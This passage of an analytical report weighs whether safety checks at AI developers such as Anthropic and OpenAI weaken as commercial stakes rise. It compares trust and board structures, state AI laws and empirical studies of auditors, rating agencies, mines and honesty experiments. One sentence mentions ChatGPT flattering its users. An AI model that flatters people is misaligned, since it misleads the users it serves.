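The trustees also cannot veto a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and can then ask the directors to intervene.

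The trustees have the advantage of holding no shares, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. They have plenty of experience with hard decisions but would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model was.

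### Changing the trust's powers

Outsiders have long suspected that shareholders could get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. An older charter, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines, allowed such changes with the support of either 85% of the voting shares or large majorities of particular share classes. By October 2026, loops could find no override in the charter and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

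Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

Needing the employees' agreement is a serious obstacle if they care about safety, as many seem to. But executives and staff together defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If the trust's directors blocked a release worth $50 billion, employees about to sell their ordinary shares would have a strong reason to vote against the trust. Voting is much easier than threatening to resign, because employees keep their jobs whatever the result.

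Courts are unlikely to step in if Anthropic's trustees are too lenient. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, the trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can sue the trustees, and so can stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Those stockholders might sue over a decision that cost them $50 billion, but they are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing a danger that was profitable.

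### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI put its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose the change. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Microsoft's 27% stake gives it no say in choosing them.

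On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two, so OpenAI's rule is much stricter on paper. OpenAI's foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it.

If this committee withheld a model at a cost of $50 billion, investors could not vote to reverse the decision, but the foundation's board could reverse it by replacing the committee's members. After the restructuring, nearly all the same people, including Altman, sat on the foundation's board and the company's. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and the conditions called for a second such director within a year. Directors on both boards have to consider revenue in some meetings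 and ignore it in others.

The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its 26% of OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion in 2026, so a 3% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $6 billion. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The directors can't keep this money, but people who run a charity tend to care about how much it can give away. Anthropic's trust has no such stake in Anthropic's success.

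The two attorneys general may be OpenAI's most independent check, since they have no OpenAI shares and don't need Microsoft's computers. OpenAI must tell them in advance about major changes to its governance. The Harvard chapter notes that typically only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce a non-profit's duties. But attorneys general move slowly and may not hear about a dispute unless an insider reports it.

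There is no public record of the committee halting a release that OpenAI's executives wanted. When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it attributed the decision to its own researchers' concerns.

### Pressure from people who don't need votes

Both companies have protected safety decisions well against shareholder votes, takeovers and most shareholder lawsuits. They have done much less to protect those decisions from customers or from the superstakeholders identified as a risk in the Harvard chapter.

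Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic without votes because they supply it with computing power. If a long delay left Anthropic short of cash, it might have to ask them for easier terms, and they could ask for a faster release in return. Customers can also put pressure on Anthropic by moving to a rival.

Ordinary shareholders can also put pressure on a company by selling. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so when the price falls, it has to give them more shares or risk losing them to competitors. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience. It may also need patience from employees, whose pay depends partly on the share price.

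All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their personal losses when the share price falls. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 3% fall costs each of them about $600 million. After the donations, the same fall would cost each about $120 million. The Class F share makes giving easier, because a founder can donate as much as 98% of their shares and still have a say in the controlling vote.

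This reduces the commercial stakes for the most powerful people at the company, which few other governance measures do. It doesn't remove them, since a founder who plans to spend billions on curing diseases still wants a high share price. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, whose 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, also gains from a high share price.

### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

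Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that "self-appointed mission guardians", who can override investors without answering to them, may harm both the investors and the mission. This is nearly the opposite of the critics' main fear, that investors will defeat the people who protect a company's mission. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was the only company to try such guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

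Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises the dispute between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. The two sides kept their disagreements mostly private for two decades, until Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories.

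The announcement led to lawsuits and contributed to a loss of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value. Several American states withdrew a total of almost $1 billion in pension money, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever eventually transferred the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories, so the sales continued. Investors had lost money and the board hadn't achieved its aim, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

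They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when directors put investors' money at risk by firing Altman and then lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left.

The warning is worth taking seriously, but it rests on only two cases, and the commercial side won both. The guardians had the legal right to decide, but they didn't control enough of what the business needed to carry out their decisions. Unilever could transfer the sales rights, and OpenAI's staff could leave. Both cases therefore fit the critics' argument at least as well as Fried and Reiter's. They show that guardians can fail badly when they challenge the commercial side without the power to win, but not what would happen if guardians won.

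The stakes of an ice cream boycott also differ from those of withholding an AI model. A boycott that costs investors billions and changes nothing has clearly failed. But if withholding a model costs $50 billion and removes a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, it prevents $100 billion in expected harm, twice its cost, even though investors are worse off.

Fried and Reiter think their argument can explain why Anthropic gave itself a "kill switch", which in the arrangement they studied let a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They acknowledge that the switch might also make the guardians less effective at protecting safety. To illustrate the possible loss of protection, suppose guardians block ten releases, each at a cost to investors of $10 billion. Six of the models are dangerous, and blocking each of those spares outsiders $30 billion of expected harm, while the other four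 are harmless. Together the blocks cost investors $100 billion and spare outsiders $180 billion.

But investors who care only about money would want to use the switch on all ten blocks, because each one costs them the same. Requiring a large majority makes the switch harder to use but doesn't help anyone tell the four mistakes from the six good decisions. The founders and employees now seem to hold the switch. They understand the models better than the investors do, but many of them also have most of their wealth in the company.

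### Tying pay and debt to safety

The Harvard chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. This would offset part of the employees' commercial stake, but it wouldn't strengthen any check.

Suppose an employee expects 1,000 shares worth $100 each, 200 of which depend on the company meeting a safety target. A delay that lowers the share price by 3% costs the employee $3,000. If releasing the model now makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to miss the target, the release costs the employee an average of 40 shares, or $4,000, so the employee should prefer the delay. If the release raises that risk by only 10 points, its expected cost is $2,000 and the employee should prefer the release.

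These awards usually pay out after three years, so a danger that appears in the fifth year does not affect them. The chapter recommends that an outside referee like Anthropic's trust judge whether the company met the target, because a board that has drifted could be too generous. A target of few reported accidents would also give staff a reason not to report them.

The chapter's other remedy is debt that becomes more expensive if a company abandons its mission. A company wouldn't have to repay a *corporate social responsibility bond* if it met its social goals. A second kind of cheap debt would turn into shares if the founders dropped the mission, shrinking existing owners' stakes. If Anthropic had sold $20 billion of corporate social responsibility bonds tied to its promise to pause, withdrawing the promise in February 2026 would have cost it $20 billion. Anthropic might then have kept the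 promise if doing so was likely to cost $5 billion, but not if a pause could cost hundreds of billions.

A developer could also use the money from such debt to pay staff and suppliers in cash, so fewer of them would need to be paid in shares. But a lender who hopes never to be repaid is making a donation, and according to the chapter, startups probably couldn't find enough such lenders. Anthropic is in a better position now that it can sell securities to the general public, though the public probably wouldn't donate anything close to the $93.5 billion it paid for the company's shares.

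### Outside evaluators and state laws

Gadinis also argues, in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". Outside evaluators like those now working with Anthropic could be part of it. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators don't change the commercial stakes, but they strengthen a check by telling directors and trustees things that executives might leave out. OpenAI's old board would have benefited from such help. But evaluators can't stop a release, and the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

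State laws are harder to escape. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

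The California, New York and Illinois laws strengthen internal checks mainly by getting information out of the company. An overruled safety team in California has some legal protection if it reports a serious danger to the authorities, and an auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether the company followed its own rules. But none of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The fines are also too small to affect the commercial stakes much. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's.

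California's law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company's lawyers may prefer a vague promise to one that the state can enforce. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it is allowed to weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the second month after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons, and a fine of $1 million would hardly have worried it.

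### Amodei's proposed federal law

Amodei proposes a federal law that would go much further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Giving the government the power to block training would create a check outside the company, held by officials who lose no money when they refuse. They might still give in for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind China. The government also punished Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its model, so it might not always use this power for safety.

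A compulsory wait would also reduce the commercial stakes, because rivals would have to wait too. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor and waited 60 days alone, its lead would shrink to about one month. If both waited, the lead would stay at three months, and Anthropic's safety team would no longer have to persuade anyone to give up most of it. The rule would therefore remove much of the loss that pay schemes and bonds try to compensate people for.

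To work this well, the wait would have to cover every serious competitor, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none "much stronger" than the last. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, so even if no company avoided it, its value would probably depend mostly on what developers do with the time.

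## Statistical studies from other industries

Someone at an AI developer has to apply even good rules while money is at stake. AI developers have made too few such decisions for anyone to calculate how often financial interests override the rules. Auditors, credit rating agencies, factories, mines and airlines have made many thousands of these decisions, and economists have used their records to measure whether checks weaken as more money depends on them.

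### Auditors and their largest clients

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. If an auditor seriously doubts that a company will survive another year, it must add a *going-concern warning* to its report. Companies are more likely to change auditors after such a warning. With a larger client, the auditor has more fees to lose by giving a warning and investors have more to lose if the auditor doesn't warn them, so the stakes are correlated.

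Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, asked whether local offices of the five biggest accounting firms were more lenient with their most important clients. No client made up 0.2% of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Losing a big client could lead to job cuts and lower pay for the partner in charge.

One study covered 2,439 American companies that were losing money or running short of cash in 1996, of which 224 (9.2%) received a warning from their auditor. Among companies in similar financial condition, those that made up more of their audit office's business were more likely to receive one. The study estimated that an extra ten percentage points of the office's business would raise a typical company's chance of a warning from 9.2% to about 10.2%. If a client's share of the business made no difference, a result this strong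 would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

A second test, on 4,952 companies, gave a much clearer result. Auditors seemed to give important clients less freedom to adjust reported profits through *accruals*, the parts of profit that don't correspond to cash received or paid.

Lawsuits and reputation could explain why an auditor would be stricter with a client that pays more. Suppose a small client pays $1 million a year, and its investors would lose $20 million if it collapsed after a clean report. A large client pays $10 million a year, and its investors would lose $2 billion. Each client has a 2% chance of collapsing and leaving the auditor liable for the whole loss, and either would leave if the auditor issued a warning. Keeping quiet about the small client costs the auditor an expected $400,000 and saves $1 million in fees. Keeping quiet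 about the large one costs an expected $40 million and saves only $10 million, so an auditor who cared only about money would issue a warning about the large client but not the small one.

In this example, the fee grows tenfold and the possible damages a hundredfold, so resistance grows faster than pressure. The numbers are invented, but Reynolds and Francis calculated that a real claim for damages over a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms.

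The main weakness of their study is how it measures a client's importance. They lacked data on fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales, which greatly shrinks the difference between large and small clients. A client with sales of $10 billion counts for only about 1.75 times as much as one with sales of $10 million. A client's share then depends mostly on how many clients the office has, so the study largely compares small offices with big ones. Leaving out the smallest and largest offices barely changed the results, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the problem.

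Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000. The commission was proposing to ban auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and Francis argued that auditors' dependence on large clients' fees was no reason for a ban. Fifteen months later Enron, one of the biggest clients of Arthur Andersen's Houston office, went bankrupt after an accounting fraud, and Andersen collapsed the following year. Auditors can be strict with large clients on average and still give in to their most important one.

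Reynolds and Francis had mentioned how that could happen. The local office gets most of the benefit of keeping a client, but the whole firm pays for any lawsuit. Employees of an AI developer who can sell their shares soon after a release are in much the same position as the local office.

### Fees and warnings in later studies

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between going-concern warnings and what a client paid for auditing, for other services or in total. This counts against the critics' view that fees impair auditors' independence, but it also doesn't support the idea that auditors are stricter with clients who pay more.

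A study like this can easily miss a real effect, as *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* also notes. If auditors warned 10% of distressed clients who pay low fees and only 8% of those who pay high fees, a study of 1,000 clients in each group would find no statistically significant difference about two times in three.

Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors in Australia gave fewer warnings to distressed clients who paid them more for other services. The fees may have made the auditors reluctant to issue warnings, but the profession's explanation is that auditors learn more about a client by advising it and so make better judgments. The lower number of warnings doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

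American auditors became stricter with their most important clients for a short time after Enron. Earlier research had found no link in 2001 between an auditor's dependence on a client's fees and its likelihood of warning that the client might fail, but a positive link in 2003, just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for auditors. Kao, Li and Zhang extended the data to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?* and found little link after 2003. They concluded that the profession had probably been reacting to public scrutiny. The law stayed in force, so it can't alone explain why the extra strictness faded.

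### Rating agencies and their best customers

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until the 1970s investors paid for ratings, but the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, now charge the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of their income came from rating *mortgage-backed securities*, which pass the payments on thousands of home loans to investors. In 2007 and 2008, the agencies downgraded thousands of these and similar securities, many of which had started with the top rating.

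The finance researchers He, Qian and Strahan looked for signs of rating agencies' favouritism in the prices of mortgage-backed securities. According to *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015), they found that investors demanded higher yields on securities from issuers with a large market share, as if they suspected the agencies of rating big customers too generously. This evidence is weakened by its reliance on investors' opinions, and large issuers may also differ from small ones in ways unrelated to ratings.

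Efing and Hau tried to avoid both problems. They compared ratings with measures of risk, such as how many of the underlying loans were soon at least 90 days overdue, and compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. If S&P also rated the bank's deals more favourably than Fitch did, the bank's general quality couldn't explain the difference.

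Their data covered 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, nearly all European, and 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They converted each deal's ratings into the interest that investors typically demanded for such ratings. When an issuer brought an agency roughly four times as much business, the implied interest rate above the market benchmark was 41% lower, a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points from an average of 0.10. On a $2 billion deal, about the average size, this would save the issuer some $800,000 a year if investors trusted the ratings.

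All three agencies gave these favours, which were larger for deals with many layers and for those issued in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. The US Justice Department later sued S&P over its ratings and quoted a 2004 memo that gave managers responsible for client relationships a role in discussions of rating criteria.

Efing and Hau's result doesn't fully settle what caused what. An issuer might take more of its business to whichever agency honestly rates its deals highest, a practice called *rating shopping*. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) explains that this can inflate published ratings even if no agency yields to pressure, because each agency makes innocent mistakes and the issuer picks the agency whose mistake is most favorable. Either practice misleads investors, but a stricter agency would help only if the agencies had been yielding to pressure.

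More recent evidence suggests that commercial pressure affects credit ratings. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied companies whose loans become more expensive if their credit rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when the downgrade would have raised their borrowing costs, especially if the company was among the agency's most profitable clients. The companies' choice of loan didn't explain the result, and legal settlements between the agencies and the US government didn't end the practice.

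Payments for services other than ratings seem to affect credit rating agencies too. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the economists Baghai and Becker used data from India, where regulators made agencies disclose these payments, and concluded that they remain a source of conflicts of interest. In 2015, Moody's earned $1.2 billion from other services and $2.3 billion from ratings.

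### Why rating agencies gave way more than auditors

An auditor's worst mistakes are easy to see. If a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean report, investors know which firm signed it and whom to sue. Bad ratings of mortgage-backed securities can take longer to notice, because the securities may pay normally for years and hardly any fail during a boom. American courts also often treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech, which made lawsuits against rating agencies harder to win.

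The agencies' customers could also threaten to leave more credibly than auditors' clients could. An issuer could take its next deal to one of two large competitors, and an agency typically received its full fee only if it published a rating. Reynolds and Francis cite research in which companies that changed auditors after a going-concern warning didn't get a more favourable report from the new one, which suggests that a client gains little by leaving.

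Concern for reputation keeps a check strict only if its customers want it to be strict, and some investors had reasons to like inflated credit ratings rather than punish the agencies that issued them. Regulations often let financial institutions hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a buyer could benefit from an inflated rating. Efing and Hau also mention theories in which too many investors simply trust the agencies.

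Some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured leniency. An auditor either gives a going-concern warning or doesn't, while a rating agency can raise a rating by a single step. Small favours are easier to give, and to detect statistically, on a fine scale. An AI developer's risk report might allow similar favours, since staff who would never call a dangerous model safe might still describe its risk as "low" instead of "moderate".

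### Injuries at companies that barely meet their targets

Studies of auditors and rating agencies measure judgments. Researchers have also measured physical harm, mostly to workers.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched 35,350 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 American companies, covering 2002 to 2011, with analysts' forecasts of the companies' profits. Companies that exactly met or just beat the forecast had about 12% more injuries than others. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. At a company with 10,000 workers, that would mean about 46 more injuries a year.

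Caskey and Ozel linked the higher injury rates at companies that barely met earnings forecasts to cuts in discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision, and to more output per worker. They can't show that trying to meet the forecasts caused the injuries, because these companies may be under strain for other reasons.

If they are right, though, the pressure depends less on the size of a company's profits than on how close it is to a target. A company that will easily beat its forecast has no need to rush, but one that is a penny short may have a lot at stake. In 2004, eBay missed a forecast by one cent per share and its share price fell by 22%.

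*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between earnings expectations and employee safety was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. This suggests that a check weakens less when somebody with power makes harm expensive for the company.

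Attention from the stock market can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, particularly where unions and internal governance are weak. Managers of these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting their results. This is compatible with analysts' targets being dangerous, because the same analysts can also ask awkward questions about accidents.

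### Having money and having money at stake

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that companies short of money had more injuries. They linked US injury records to company accounts from 2002 to 2009. A debt-to-assets ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year.

Because indebted companies might be badly run in other ways, they also studied three events that suddenly changed some companies' cash: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and swings in the oil price. They estimated that a similarly large increase in cash flow cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. None of the events was a true experiment, and the affected companies may have differed from the rest. But the results were broadly the same across the three events, which affected different companies.

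An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it measured violations rather than injuries. A company can save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries increase after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain influence over how it is run, probably because they push it to cut costs. Critics similarly describe investors gaining power over an AI developer when it needs money, but the danger in this study arises when a company is in trouble, not when its products are selling unusually well.

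Airlines show a similar pattern. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tracked 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with more accidents the following year, particularly at smaller carriers. The study's main weakness is that accidents are rare, at about three per million departures for these airlines in the early 1980s, so a few bad years could affect the result. Earlier studies with less data found little connection between profits and accidents.

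These findings seem to support a rich developer's case, but they don't cover what happens when caution becomes more expensive. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of having more cash from the effect of caution costing more in American metal mines. When the price of copper rises, a copper mine has more cash to spend on safer equipment. But each hour a miner spends in safety training also costs the mine more, because the copper the miner could have produced in that hour is worth more.

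Charles and colleagues used quarterly prices of 16 metals over three decades. World markets set these prices, so a mine's management can hardly have caused them. After a 1% rise in the price of its metal, a mine's injury rate rose by 0.15%. Its workers also put in 0.33% more hours, so total injuries rose by almost 0.5%. Violations of safety rules rose by 0.13%, including more that inspectors blamed on negligence or wilful misconduct, so fatigue was not the whole explanation.

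Another comparison covered mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. If the price of zinc rises, the owner of a zinc mine and a copper mine can spend some of the extra money at the copper mine, where an hour of training costs no more than before. In such cases, injuries fell at the mine whose metal hadn't changed in price. A company therefore seems to become safer when it has more money, but less safe when it can make more money by hurrying.

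Of these studies, the mining study comes closest to testing the second part of the critics' argument, and it supports them. But the effect is modest: if it scales evenly, a 20% rise in the metal's price would raise the injury rate by about 3%. The mines became slightly less careful, but they were far from abandoning safety for money. The study also covers only short-term price changes and injuries to the mines' own workers, whom managers know and have to replace.

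### Deadlines

A release date can put pressure on a check even if the people applying it have no financial interest in the result. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has deadlines for deciding whether to approve new drugs. Drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals from the market and severe warnings, than drugs it approved at other times.

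Few approved drugs are withdrawn, so the comparison depends on small numbers, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult drugs may also take longest to review and so end up close to the deadline. But OpenAI's safety staff similarly hurried to test GPT-4o in time for its launch.

The drug evidence also matters for laws that would let officials block dangerous AI training. If training could go ahead unless officials decided within 30 days, they might approve difficult cases just before the deadline. Amodei's proposed waiting period sets a minimum wait, not a deadline, so it wouldn't create this pressure.

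### After a disaster

Mining also gives the best evidence of how people respond when a check fails publicly. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, examined American coal mines in states that had a mining disaster. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates at these mines fell by somewhere between 18% and 80%, and productivity fell by 11%. The range is wide because serious accidents are rare. The lost production cost about two and a half times the estimated value of the injuries and deaths avoided.

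The mines evidently accepted a large commercial cost, perhaps too large. It's harder to know how long such caution lasts. Auditors became stricter after Enron, but the effect was gone within a few years.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also followed security incidents, so they may fit the same pattern. If so, its caution should fade after a year or two without an embarrassing incident, even if its models keep getting more dangerous. A developer that stayed as careful through a long period without incidents would be better evidence of a strong check than one that paused after an incident.

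### Liability and visible failure at AI developers

The studies suggest that a check becomes stricter as the stakes grow if the loss from a mistake grows faster than the gain from staying quiet, and if outsiders can soon see the mistake and trace it to whoever made it. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

Anthropic's high value gives its owners a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, up to the limit set by the judgment-proof argument. But the accounting firms also had a lot to lose, and Andersen's Houston office still didn't stop Enron. The effect on release decisions depends on whether the people who make them will share in the loss.

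Some failures are easier to notice than others. ChatGPT's users could see its flattery, but if a terrorist used a model's advice to grow a virus, investigators might take years to find out which model had helped, or might never find out. The dangers of gradually automating AI research are even harder to notice, because there may be no single mistake to find. Evidence from rating agencies suggests that checks will be weakest for complicated dangers like these, and during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

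### Cash and quarterly targets

Anthropic's share sale should make caution easier, just as extra money from an owner's other mines does for a mine. A large rise in what customers would pay for its next model should make caution harder, because each week of delay would lose more revenue. Anthropic has had both over the past year, and the mining study suggests that the value of the delayed product usually matters more.

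OpenAI, with its heavy losses, looks more like the indebted factories in Cohn and Wardlaw's data, yet it still paused some of its training. One company's choices can't disprove the average pattern, but they show that it fits individual companies only loosely.

Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, analysts will forecast its profits every quarter, which exposes it to the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied. If their finding carries over, Anthropic's safety staff should also have the most trouble getting a release delayed when profits are just short of a forecast near the end of a quarter, and less trouble when profits are far above or below it. In a few years, outsiders could look for this pattern by comparing release dates with quarterly results.

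### Too few customers for an independent check

A developer's safety team gets all of its income from one employer, whereas the average client provided 8% of the income of an auditor's office. The team also has no other clients who would value a reputation for strictness, though such a reputation may help its members find another job.

Outside evaluators could be more independent, but they would have few frontier developers as clients. An Australian auditing standard suggested that an audit office should be wary of getting more than about 15% of its fees from one client. To stay below that, an evaluator with no other business would need at least seven developers paying equal amounts, and the Future of Life Institute graded only nine. The market would look more like the market for rating mortgage-backed securities, where a few large repeat customers could take their next deal to a competitor.

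This could become a practical problem in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual audits of large developers. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one, and an auditor that loses one client may lose a quarter of its income. A state could reduce the problem by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fund that all the developers pay into. An auditor would then risk much less by being strict with one developer.

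## Experiments on whether larger sums weaken honesty and judgment

An auditor who is lenient with a big client may be lying, or may sincerely think the client's finances are sound. Audit records rarely show which, and they can't show what the same auditor would have done for less money. Experimenters can learn more because they set the amount at stake, assign people to different amounts at random and often know the right answer.

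### Lost wallets in 40 countries

For *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office or similar place, said it had been lying in the street, and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case, and most held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

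Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees in those three countries reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

A lost wallet is a small example of correlated stakes, since every extra dollar increases both the finder's temptation and the owner's loss. In this experiment, finders' reluctance to keep the money grew faster than their temptation to take it. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this, because security cameras, witnesses and stricter laws on lost property made little difference to the pattern. Finders also generally left the cash in the wallets they returned. When the researchers collected some of the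 wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

People reported lost wallets partly out of concern for the owner. When the researchers left the key out of wallets containing $13.45, reporting fell by 9.2 percentage points, even though the key was useful only to the owner. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues think larger sums made people more honest because people dislike seeing themselves as thieves.

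Few people expected this result. A sample of 299 people predicted that reporting in the United States would fall from 73% to 55% as the money rose from nothing to $94.15. A sample of 279 academic economists predicted a slight fall, from 69% to 66%. The critics of AI developers rely on much the same intuition about money, so the fact that their argument sounds plausible isn't much evidence for it.

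But someone who keeps a stranger's $94 knows they have taken another person's money. A safety reviewer who approves a risky model takes nothing from anyone at the time and can call the decision a matter of judgment, so they may never feel like a thief.

### Lying for larger payments

Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, had 560 people play a computer game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player uncovered a number from one to six and then reported a number, and higher reports paid more. Depending on the group, a report earned 10 to 60 cents, €1 to €6, or €4 to €24. Players lied much less at the highest rate of pay than at the two lower ones.

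The researchers promised anonymity and no punishment, but they could see the true numbers, so players may have worried more about looking like liars when the sums were large. Some experiments remove that worry by asking people only whether a die matched a number they had picked in their heads, which nobody else can check. Most experiments in which people report a result find that larger payments make little difference to lying. But according to Le Maux and colleagues, Kajackaite and Gneezy found that lying increased with the payment once people no longer had to fear exposure.

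Some false statements at an AI developer are much easier to expose than others. Outside evaluators can repeat a test of whether a model helps with virology, but nobody can prove that a reviewer who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 5,000 believed it was 1 in 1,000. If Kajackaite and Gneezy's result applies to AI developers, large sums should distort estimates like the reviewer's the most.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 558 experiments on four kinds of task. In 33 studies, the experimenters had offered some people, chosen at random, a larger reward for lying than others. The larger reward led to more lying in only one kind of task, the *sender–receiver game*. In this game, a sender tells another player which of two options pays that player more, and usually profits if the other player believes a lie. Even in this game, how much larger the reward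 was didn't predict how much more people lied.

The sender–receiver game is the task that most resembles a company telling the public that its model is safe. Across these games, each extra dollar the sender could gain was associated with about one percentage point more false messages, and each extra dollar the receiver could lose with about one point fewer. If both stakes rose by the same amount, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The critics' argument that rising stakes weaken honesty therefore requires the effect of the sender's gain to outweigh the effect of the receiver's loss.

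That calculation compares experiments that differ in many other ways. The blog Data Colada objects that even studies in which people flip a coin and report the result are too different to combine. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so researchers had probably left some disappointing results unpublished. The 33 randomised studies are more reliable because each compares people within the same experiment.

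### Several months' income

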